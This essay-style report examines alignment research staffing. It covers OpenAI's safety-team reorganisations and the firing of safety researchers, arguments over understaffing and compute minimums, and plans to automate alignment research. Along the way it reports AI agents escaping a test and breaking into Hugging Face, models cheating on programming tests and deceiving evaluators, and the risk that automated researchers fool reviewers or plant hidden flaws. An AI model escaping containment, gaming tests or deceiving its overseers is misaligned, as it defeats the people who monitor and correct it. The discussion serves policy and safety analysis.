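A month earlier Altman had announced a new team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. Data Phoenix describes its job as explaining OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and checking that the company's internal operations fitted the mission. In February 2026 OpenAI closed the team and moved its staff to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. According to Çıtak (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the six or seven people would do similar work in their new roles. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by August. The team did not do technical alignment research, so its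 closure does not count as a loss of alignment researchers.

The July 2026 reorganisation affected many more technical safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. His responsibilities included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

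A dispute followed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tests whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved its senior members into existing teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It said it had strong research leaders in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*.

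In both accounts, specialists in separate subjects do the work, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement names the person they report to, but it doesn't say how many there are or whether they share a budget.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were all on its safety staff. David Robinson, a senior figure in Safety Systems, had resigned a few days earlier. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), he then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

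The dismissals followed a summer of serious incidents that had led OpenAI to pause some of its training. In July, a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although he said talking to METR was part of his job. His account and those of his colleagues appear in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

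The Wall Street Journal gave more detail later in October, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with that person. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also said they had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand.

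That warning bears directly on scalable oversight. Current reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and people can read it for signs that something is wrong. A design that moved this reasoning out of view would remove one of the few tools people have for supervising work they couldn't do themselves. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models open to this kind of monitoring.

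OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed that companies across the industry should commit to keeping models open to monitoring. There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. Korbak kept his job for about three weeks after an 11 September post, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, in which he said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

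Outsiders cannot judge who is right because the evidence is private. Both sides could be telling much of the truth, since people whose work involves outside evaluators have many chances to break a rule about confidential information. OpenAI also decides which contacts with evaluators to permit. Later that month it said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. That same month, Anthropic offered METR "employee-like access", but it too withheld information about model designs.

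### A separate team or a merged one

Since 2024, OpenAI has defended merging safety into research, saying that year that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. On this view, safety researchers are most useful working beside the people who train the models, because their methods then reach the product quickly. With InstructGPT, for example, an alignment team's method became the default for paying customers.

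The published record partly supports this view. In the Future of Life Institute's tally, OpenAI's safety papers rose sharply in 2024 and fell back only partly in 2025, so publication didn't collapse when the Superalignment team closed. Some of the 2024 papers probably came from work the team had already begun.

Critics worry about what happens when safety and product deadlines conflict. A separate team has a leader whose job is to argue for it, and outsiders can at least see when it closes. If its researchers are scattered, they answer to managers with other goals, and their work can shrink without an announcement. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before launching it in 2024. Kokotajlo said that what people inside the company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on their own incentives. Tech Brew reported that when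 The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have been confused, but critics would expect such an answer from a company with no team of that name.

Superalignment complicates the critics' case, however, because it was a separate team with a public mandate, led by the chief scientist, and it still couldn't get the chips. Executives outside the team controlled the quarterly budget. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, which might give safety more influence over how the company allocates compute. It might also mean that one person privately settles a conflict that two executives would previously have had to argue out. Outsiders can't tell which has happened because OpenAI doesn't publish how many people and how much compute each project had before and after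 July 2026.

Influence at OpenAI doesn't always depend on being in a large team. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small number of sought-after researchers have helped push the company towards supporting regulation, because it can't easily replace them. Curi notes that the dismissals showed the limits of this influence.

By April 2024, OpenAI's group working on superhuman AI had more than tripled in a year, from about seven people to about 25 or more. That growth would have looked encouraging to anyone who saw only the headcount, but the team's requests for chips had been refused, it had no leader who could overturn those refusals, and within weeks it was gone. This is one company's history, told largely by people who left, and other laboratories may treat their alignment teams better. Still, it shows that even an accurate published headcount isn't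 enough for outsiders to judge how much alignment research a team is able to do. They would also need figures for compute and some account of who controls the budget.

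## The case that alignment is understaffed

These headcounts don't show how many alignment researchers would be enough. The best-known argument that there are far too few is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in the 2023 blog post that gave the ratio of 300 to 1. He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner argued that few people worked on alignment and that very few of them worked on its central difficulty. He wrote that there was "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day". He also argued that the problem could be solved. If he was right on these points, talented newcomers and money would make an unusually large difference.

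The research itself troubled him more than the numbers. He thought the central difficulty was supervising systems whose work people could no longer judge, and that most of the field was avoiding it. He expected training on human preferences to fail on such systems. He compared interpretability to making a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics when somebody is about to switch it on. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for mathematical proofs, although nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments. He thought work on abstract decision theory was even further from real systems.

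He had a higher opinion of scalable oversight, which he called "probably the closest to an actual, plausible plan we've got", but he thought it should be the backup. Laboratories would be using roughly aligned systems to help align stronger ones, and hoping that progress was slow enough for them to correct mistakes. He expected this to end in ambiguous evidence, so a company would have to decide whether to release a system without knowing if it was safe.

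His optimism came from treating alignment as a machine-learning problem, on which researchers could now run experiments. For example, he was excited by a method that could detect whether a model was being honest without needing people to supply the right answers. Researchers could test it on current models, and it might still work on models that knew more than the researchers did. He gave little weight to the lack of progress so far, because the effort spent on alignment "wouldn't have been sufficient to build GPT-4" either.

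A field that has barely tried will have few results whether or not its problem is solvable, so the scarcity of results in alignment is not a reason for either pessimism or optimism. Aschenbrenner's aim was to get an AI system to reliably do what its operator tells it to do. This is narrower than the aim assumed by one reader, who objected that alignment may be impossible because people, companies and countries want incompatible things.

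His conclusion about returns relied on the size of the machine-learning profession. If 1% of his estimated 100,000 researchers had switched to alignment, they would have outnumbered the existing 300 by more than three to one. He wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. But his plan required newcomers who were good at the hard part of alignment, and by his own account OpenAI already wanted more alignment researchers than it could find. Money would relieve that shortage only if it attracted or trained researchers with the right skills.

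### Who works on the hard part

By 2026 there were about twice as many technical safety researchers as in 2022, but *PSA*, a notice posted that year by two people who work on AI safety, still claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they listed were ARC, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They wrote that most other safety researchers did indirect work such as capability evaluations, risk assessment and policy. They later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line.

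ARC comes first on their list, yet Aschenbrenner had cited its work as an example of research unlikely to help. So people can agree that hardly anyone works on the core of the problem and still disagree about who does.

One commenter on *PSA* put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, including those who study scalable supervision, interpretability and how models generalise, and those who probe models for bad behaviour. The commenter admired ARC's work but thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss everyone else's. Many researchers hope to align systems slightly more capable than humans and then use those systems to help align the next ones, so work on current models would be a step towards that goal.

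The disagreement depends on whether methods developed on today's models will carry over to superhuman systems. Another commenter summarised the case for doubt by saying that anyone trying to align a current system will be drawn to whatever works soonest, which may work only because the system is weak. Nobody can settle this directly until superhuman systems exist. The estimate of how many people work on alignment can be a few dozen or a few hundred, depending on whether current methods will carry over.

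### Reasons that don't depend on the ratio

When nobody knows which approach will work, there is a case for trying several at once. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of success, a field that tries all ten has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Real approaches aren't independent, because several oversight methods assume that checking work, with the right help, is easier than producing it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this assumption is false and all of these methods fail, and that if it is true, each independently has a 20% chance of working. One method still has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of ten works is only about 45%, and adding more could never raise it above 50%. An eleventh team would do more good by working on a method that doesn't depend on the assumption.

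These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the point that the argument supports having enough people to test each promising approach properly. If each approach needs 15 people, ten need 150, which is probably more alignment researchers than any one laboratory has. The laboratories could divide the approaches among themselves, but Delaney and colleagues expected commercial pressure to push them all towards the same ready-to-use methods.

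Woods and Ace take the argument further in a forum essay that calls for thousands of people to work on the problem, since any newcomer might be a year away from the crucial insight. Their argument holds only if the newcomers try different approaches, because a thousand people refining preference training would add very few new ones.

Alignment teams also need more staff because they have to repeat work as models change. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) pointed out that models acquire unplanned abilities, which people often discover only after release. Larger models are harder to interpret, and some kinds of robustness fail to improve with size or get worse. A team that understood last year's model therefore has to check much of its work again. In 2023 nobody could have studied a large group of agents breaking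 out of a test together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Some evidence counts against this case. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though it warns that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. It describes both claims as intuition, which is why it calls the graphs "fake". But if alignment really is improving with capability, some failures will shrink without a matching increase in staff.

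Safety claims also need checking by people who didn't make them. Bengio and colleagues want developers to have to show that their systems are acceptably safe, with governments employing experts and outside auditors to examine the evidence. Current tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but can't reliably rule one out, so the examiners need enough skill to find what the developer missed.

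This argument supports a larger field more than it supports larger laboratory teams. A researcher who leaves a laboratory to inspect it makes the inspection possible but creates a vacancy there. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for advanced models wanted 100 staff in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example to follow because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

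### Proposed minimums

Some people who think safety gets too few resources have proposed how much it should get. Bengio and colleagues asked for a share of research budgets. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum safety compute share as part of a plan to slow AI development. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, asks for suitable resources without setting a share.

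| Proposal | What it would measure | Amount | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Share of AI research spending, by large companies and public funders | At least a third | The stakes, and rough comparability with capabilities spending |
| AI Futures Project | Share of each company's computing power | About 5% at first, later perhaps 25% | 5% is small enough to risk wasting; no reason for 25% |
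| EU code | Staff, money, information and computing power for managing severe risks | "Appropriate" to the risk | The amount should vary with the risk |

Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for a large increase in safety funding, but they don't explain why the minimum should be a third of a laboratory's research budget rather than a quarter or a half. They estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that the open problems need dedicated work because training bigger models won't solve them. They also loosely call the minimum "comparable" to capabilities funding, since a laboratory that divided its research budget between safety and capabilities could meet it and still spend twice as much on capabilities.

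The third of spending would cover a lot besides scalable oversight, including robustness, bias, dangerous-capability tests and defences against misuse. At the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, 30% of researchers worked in safety on the broad count. If spending were proportional to staff numbers, that laboratory could reach a third by expanding its misuse team, without hiring anyone to work on oversight.

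AI Futures Project chose computing power partly because auditors can check it. Its example split, for when AI can fully automate software engineering, reserves 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for making models more capable. The forecasters calculated how this split would slow capabilities, but they didn't estimate how much safety research the 25% would produce. The size of the proposed increase is also uncertain, because Gan's later economic model of the same choice simply assumed that safety gets 5% at present.

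A company could meet a compute minimum by relabelling its ordinary research as safety research. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, so it doesn't ask a regulator to separate them. Instead, the company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the reserved computing power, along with most of the code. If it did capabilities research there, it would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But under strict publication rules, a company might keep its best models and methods from safety researchers for fear of leaks. The proposal therefore starts the minimum at about 5% and raises it only once the rules seem to be producing safety research.

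The EU code comes closest to a legal duty. The European Commission (2025) calls *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signatories promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks" of their models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks, which leaves nearly everything to judgment. The regulator needs enough experts to tell when a company's judgment is wrong, and the chairs said it didn't have them.

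The code is more specific about independence. The standard way to comply includes assigning risk monitoring to at least one senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put its safety teams under a vice president of both research and safety seems to go against the spirit of this. But it doesn't necessarily break the code, because OpenAI could give the monitoring job to someone else.

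A conditional rule would avoid setting a permanent share for safety research. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies to move computing power and talent to other work once they cross one. Companies could move these resources to safety research, but they could also use them to serve customers, which would slow the dangerous work without adding any safety researchers.

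### Objections

A lopsided staffing ratio doesn't prove a shortage of safety researchers. An aircraft maker employs far more people to build planes than to certify them, and that alone doesn't mean it needs more certifiers. Defenders of the understaffing view have better evidence in the state of the research. Aircraft certifiers have established tests, whereas no one has shown that any oversight method will work on superhuman systems. Important work therefore remains undone, but this doesn't show that more people would get it done.

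Anthropic's complaint that headcounts miss safety work on other teams also has some merit. A commenter on *PSA* argued that people who make commercial models more honest learn a great deal about scalable oversight, though they rarely publish it. If those lessons carry over to stronger systems, the field is larger than outsiders think. Aschenbrenner would answer that methods which depend on human supervision will fail once people can no longer supervise the systems effectively. Counting safety staff on other teams would make the laboratories' totals more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether the lessons carry over.

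The most awkward objection for Aschenbrenner is that if most alignment researchers avoid the core difficulty, as he complains, new ones may avoid it too. If 30 people in a field of 300 worked on that difficulty, doubling the field in the same proportions would add another 30, but so would persuading 30 existing researchers to switch to it.

He would reply that he never asked for growth in the same proportions. He wanted excellent machine-learning researchers and large projects aimed directly at supervising superhuman systems, and a company could meet any of the proposed minimums with easier work. A funder could be stricter and pay only for projects that test their methods with supervisors weaker than the system they supervise, as sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments do.

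## The case that a small team can be enough

Whether a small alignment team is enough depends on its purpose. The easiest purpose is to publish useful methods, which a handful of people can do with one good paper a year. Keeping pace with releases is harder, because the team has to test every new model and fix any problems it finds before customers get it. The hardest is to justify trust in systems whose work people can no longer check. OpenAI chose this last standard for Superalignment, and said in a footnote to the announcement that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers.

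Justifying trust in even present models takes a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with assessors from four outside organisations. One of these organisations, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These included the claims that training hadn't encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

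### Methods that carry over to later models

A company that doubles its capabilities staff may not need to double its alignment staff, because one alignment method may work on everything the larger staff builds. Preference training is the best example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried it on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike recalled thinking it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't work at all. Getting it to work on Atari took many attempts and depended partly on Dario Amodei's intuitions about tuning. In 2022, InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 human comparisons.

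The argument assumes that applying a known method to a new model takes little work. But Leike himself says developers must show that each new system is sufficiently aligned, whatever they found with earlier ones. A company that goes from two releases a year to ten might not need more people to invent methods, but it would need to do about five times as much checking.

It also assumes that methods keep working, which is more doubtful. OpenAI conceded in its 2023 announcement that its existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Leike's later post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes problems that appeared when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation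 Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

Some methods keep working when the model changes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. That is useful evidence about the next release, but it can't show what will happen once a model is better than its supervisors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but treats the larger problem as unsolved. One commenter replied that companies could use today's well-aligned models to monitor the next generation. If so, a small team might accomplish a lot by reusing its tools, provided that each generation is as trustworthy as it looks, which someone would have to check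 every time.

### A few people with the right access

Ilya Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. The company describes its staff as a "lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled) and promises them "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". In July 2025 Sutskever told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do" (Safe Superintelligence, 2025).

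Neither statement describes a method or a result. The company had raised $1 billion by September 2024, so a small team can still be expensive. Because the company develops safety and capabilities "in tandem", its headcount doesn't show how many alignment researchers it has.

Still, insiders have better access, and one employee may learn more about unreleased models than many academics who have not been invited in. Even the assessors OpenAI invited can see much less than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four invited organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

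One person's judgment can also have a wide effect. Olson, in the column that Mint reprinted, notes that a single person was the primary author of Anthropic's 84-page "Constitution", the guidelines for how its Claude models should behave. But writing guidelines takes far fewer people than checking whether a model follows them.

### What the protein-folding team had

DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much a small team can do. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Olson put the core team at roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000. Williams (2020), in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*, called the team "20-strong". The slides for the Nobel lecture *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024) credit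 34 people for the second version, which is still less than 1% of 4,000.

John Jumper, who led the team, told Williams that he was one of only two members with a "bio background" when he joined, and that his colleagues learned about proteins by working on the computing problem. This supports Aschenbrenner's hope that good machine-learning researchers can move into alignment.

However, the team built on decades of other people's work. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that biologists had determined by experiment. The collection held about 190,000 structures, according to Jumper's slides, and determining a single one could take several years. Alignment researchers have no comparable collection of correct answers about superhuman systems.

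AlphaFold's developers also had a clear score to optimise. Every two years a competition called CASP tests programs on proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet released, so entrants can't look up the answers. Between competitions the team tracked its own progress on a graph. Jumper described six-month planning cycles in which the line stayed flat for about three months before an idea worked.

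The experiments could also resolve disputes about AlphaFold's predictions. In April 2020 an outside biologist, citing a paper from 2006, told the team that its model of a coronavirus protein was wrong in three ways. The team spent a month trying to make AlphaFold's prediction match the critic's claims and failed. Researchers had misinterpreted the older experiment, and AlphaFold had been right about nearly everything. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* quotes John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, as saying that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could show success "in a clean way", to itself as well as to the world.

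Alignment has scores too, but they are worse. Leike's examples include how long people take to break a model's safeguards, and how well reviewers with AI help can tell good answers from ones that researchers have deliberately spoiled. He concedes that such measures can't track progress all the way to a full solution, and that models will at some point learn to fool the people who grade them, which AlphaFold couldn't have done to improve its CASP results. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues more broadly that capabilities research can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgment that may be faulty.

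A small team with a good measure of progress finds out within months that an idea has failed. A team without one may spend years on a mistake, which makes it more useful to have several teams trying different things. AlphaFold's developers also had a problem they could finish. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the team, and Debora Marks, a biologist at Harvard, approved: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" But "done" meant success on one benchmark, and researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work. Alignment work is harder to finish because every new kind of model brings a new problem.

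### Leike's plan to replace researchers with compute

The most ambitious argument for a small team is Leike's from 2022. It goes as follows.

1. People don't have to align every future system. They only have to align one that can make more progress on alignment than they can.
2. Such a system is easier to align than an AI that runs a company. It can do without internet access, long-term goals or a lasting memory. It can also be inefficient, since it doesn't have to compete with other products.
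3. People can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it. They can therefore train the system on their judgments and throw away anything they can't verify.
4. Once the system works, a company can get more alignment research by running more copies of it, without hiring.
5. The system's most urgent task is to make its successor better aligned than itself, and the process repeats.

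Leike thought that a shortage of talent was the main obstacle to alignment research, and that this plan would remove it. OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023, when it gave its Superalignment team the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scaling it up with vast amounts of compute. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. An AI system as good as the best of them could do the work at least as well and much faster.

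The case depends almost entirely on the third step. Leike points out that sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours reviewing it. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For the most highly rated papers, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

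If these figures carried over to alignment, ten people reviewing full time could assess about 33 papers a week. Writing that many would take about 830 researchers, more than the whole technical safety field had in the September 2025 count. A small team could then be enough, provided it had an automated researcher and 12 hours were enough to review a paper.

But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both may miss the same flaw. And conference reviewers can usually assume that authors aren't trying to sabotage anyone. Leike accepts that automated alignment research needs closer scrutiny than conference papers get, because it would shape the next generation of AI and so give a misaligned system a way to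 gain power.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of the plan, argued that choosing research because it looks good to reviewers also favours research that fools them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 1,000 AI-written proposals is sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of sound proposals and 1% of flawed ones. From a million proposals, they would accept 900 sound ones and 9,990 flawed ones, or about eleven flawed for every sound one. Running more copies of the system would produce more of both and leave the proportion unchanged. More compute can therefore make up for reviewers rejecting good work, but not for their approving bad work.

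Leike replies that an imperfect measure can still be useful for a while. He adds that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, because nobody would know whose solution to adopt. This is a fair point about honest mistakes, but it is weaker against deliberate deception. In the hardest case, which Leike gives himself, someone who controls the randomness used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will approve the code. If the reviewer can't safely run the code to see what it does, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

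The second step also has critics. thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, objected that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, so people would have to solve much of the problem before they got any help with it. Leike answers that the system can be worse than people at most other things. But he also says that most daily alignment work is ordinary machine-learning research, and a system able to do that can speed up capabilities too. He expects companies to automate machine-learning research anyway. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* rejects the idea that models are already aligned well enough to take over the work.

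The fourth step depends on management as much as on technology. Leike expected asking for more chips to be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Executives routinely refused Superalignment's chip requests, which suggests that he was too hopeful.

People would also have to choose what the system works on. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike predicted that machine learning in general would get very good at designing and running experiments. He saw his team's job as automating the rest, from choosing research directions to deciding what to try next. Yet in 2022 he had said that choosing problems was the part he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. The plan could therefore work with few people, but they would need unusually good judgment, and nobody has shown how few would be enough.

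### Safety work outside the safety team

Anthropic claims that safety work happens in all its key teams. This suggests another argument for small alignment teams, that a few specialists may be enough if hundreds of engineers apply their methods. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its July 2026 reorganisation. According to 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, Mark Chen said the reorganisation would involve the safety teams earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases.

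This is really an argument that the safety workforce is larger than it looks. It may hold for keeping pace with releases, where much of the work is applying known methods. But Chen also said that OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them more often, and that coordinating safety work had become a bigger problem than ever. Spreading the work over more teams could make coordination harder.

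The arrangement also relies on people whose main job isn't safety to take it seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argued that companies need a change of culture more than specific rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his resignation essay and rates Anthropic's culture as much better than OpenAI's. Even at Anthropic, though, thezvi found staff who expected to muddle through by being good at operations. A company could have excellent safety habits and still have nobody inventing ways to supervise superhuman systems.

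### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a more modest claim in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is in a great hurry, pays lip service to AI risk and doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. He thinks those ten could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it, and that "ten is much better than zero".

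This claim is about the first few people and implies little about the hundredth. A commenter on the essay advises concerned staff not to leave companies that have very few safety employees, but thinks one more person would add much less at Anthropic, which already has many.

Other commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated what the ten could do. He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's compute. One critic started from 1%, because they would be ten of 1,000 researchers, then cut it to 0.3% because the company would value their work less than everyone else's. Superalignment reportedly got 1% to 2% with the chief scientist as a leader, so 3% looks generous for ten people without much influence. The same critic thought a well-chosen ten might achieve something but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual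 drive and political skill.

The ten would also depend on people outside the company. Shlegeris expects far more people who worry about these risks to work outside it than inside, and wants them to do research that the ten can use. The ten would need to talk to these outsiders, which can be risky. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, losing three people at once would remove nearly a third of a team of ten.

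Shlegeris doesn't claim that ten people would make such a company safe. He contrasts it with a cautious developer that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use. Suppose the careless company's chance is 40% and its ten employees cut it to 20%. Halving the risk would be an excellent result for so few people, but the remaining risk would still be twenty times the cautious developer's limit. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the ideas in the essay, has estimated that even international coordination and heavy investment in safety would only reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer.

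## The case that time, ideas and authority are the limit

Even people who think alignment is badly neglected may doubt that hiring more researchers would solve the problem. Some of the research may take years no matter how many people work on it. The field may also lack an approach worth hiring people to pursue, and a company may be free to ignore what its safety team finds.

### Research that more people can't speed up

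Suppose a team wants to know whether debate helps people judge long code changes. It trains two AI debaters, watches human judges use them, and finds that the judges trust whichever debater sounds more confident. When the team changes the training to prevent this, the debaters start using a different trick that nobody could see while the first one still worked. If each round takes six weeks and the method needs ten rounds, the project takes more than a year. Extra staff could try several fixes within each round, but nobody can start on the fifth problem until fixing the fourth has revealed it.

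Researchers call this serial time, meaning calendar time that the work needs because each step depends on the last. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish in five years. More realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but hiring more people would not shorten the 25 years that each piece takes.

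If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI two years closer would then guarantee failure, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that mixed research is good overall because it helps alignment more than capabilities. By his reasoning, even InstructGPT could have done net harm, because it made OpenAI's models much easier to sell.

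Soares's numbers are invented, and he says his real picture is more complicated. The argument depends on how much alignment research is serial. He thinks observing the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel, because many people can each study a different behaviour. He thinks theory is mostly serial, because researchers may need the right concepts before they can ask the right questions. For example, he doubts anyone could have produced general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry without years of solitary work.

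In scalable oversight, different teams can test debate, critiques and weak-to-strong training at the same time, but each method needs its own series of experiments, each building on the last. Preference training took about five years to get from Atari games to InstructGPT, though not all of that was serial time in Soares's sense, because researchers also had to wait for language models good enough to be worth aligning.

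Soares imagines a capabilities researcher replying that alignment is hard partly because nobody has a dangerous system to study, and that talent and money will arrive once somebody does. He answers that a few years at most would then remain, and that many new researchers can't make those years last longer. A commenter on his note cared more about the length of this final period, from when people understand roughly how to build AGI until it becomes strongly superhuman. The commenter guessed that each doubling of its length could be worth 0.5–1% of the future. If so, small early accelerations matter less than Soares thinks, and slowing the last few years matters more.

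Better tools can turn some serial work into parallel work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. The essay argues that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work. The equivalent for alignment would be a small model whose failures reliably predicted those of a large one.

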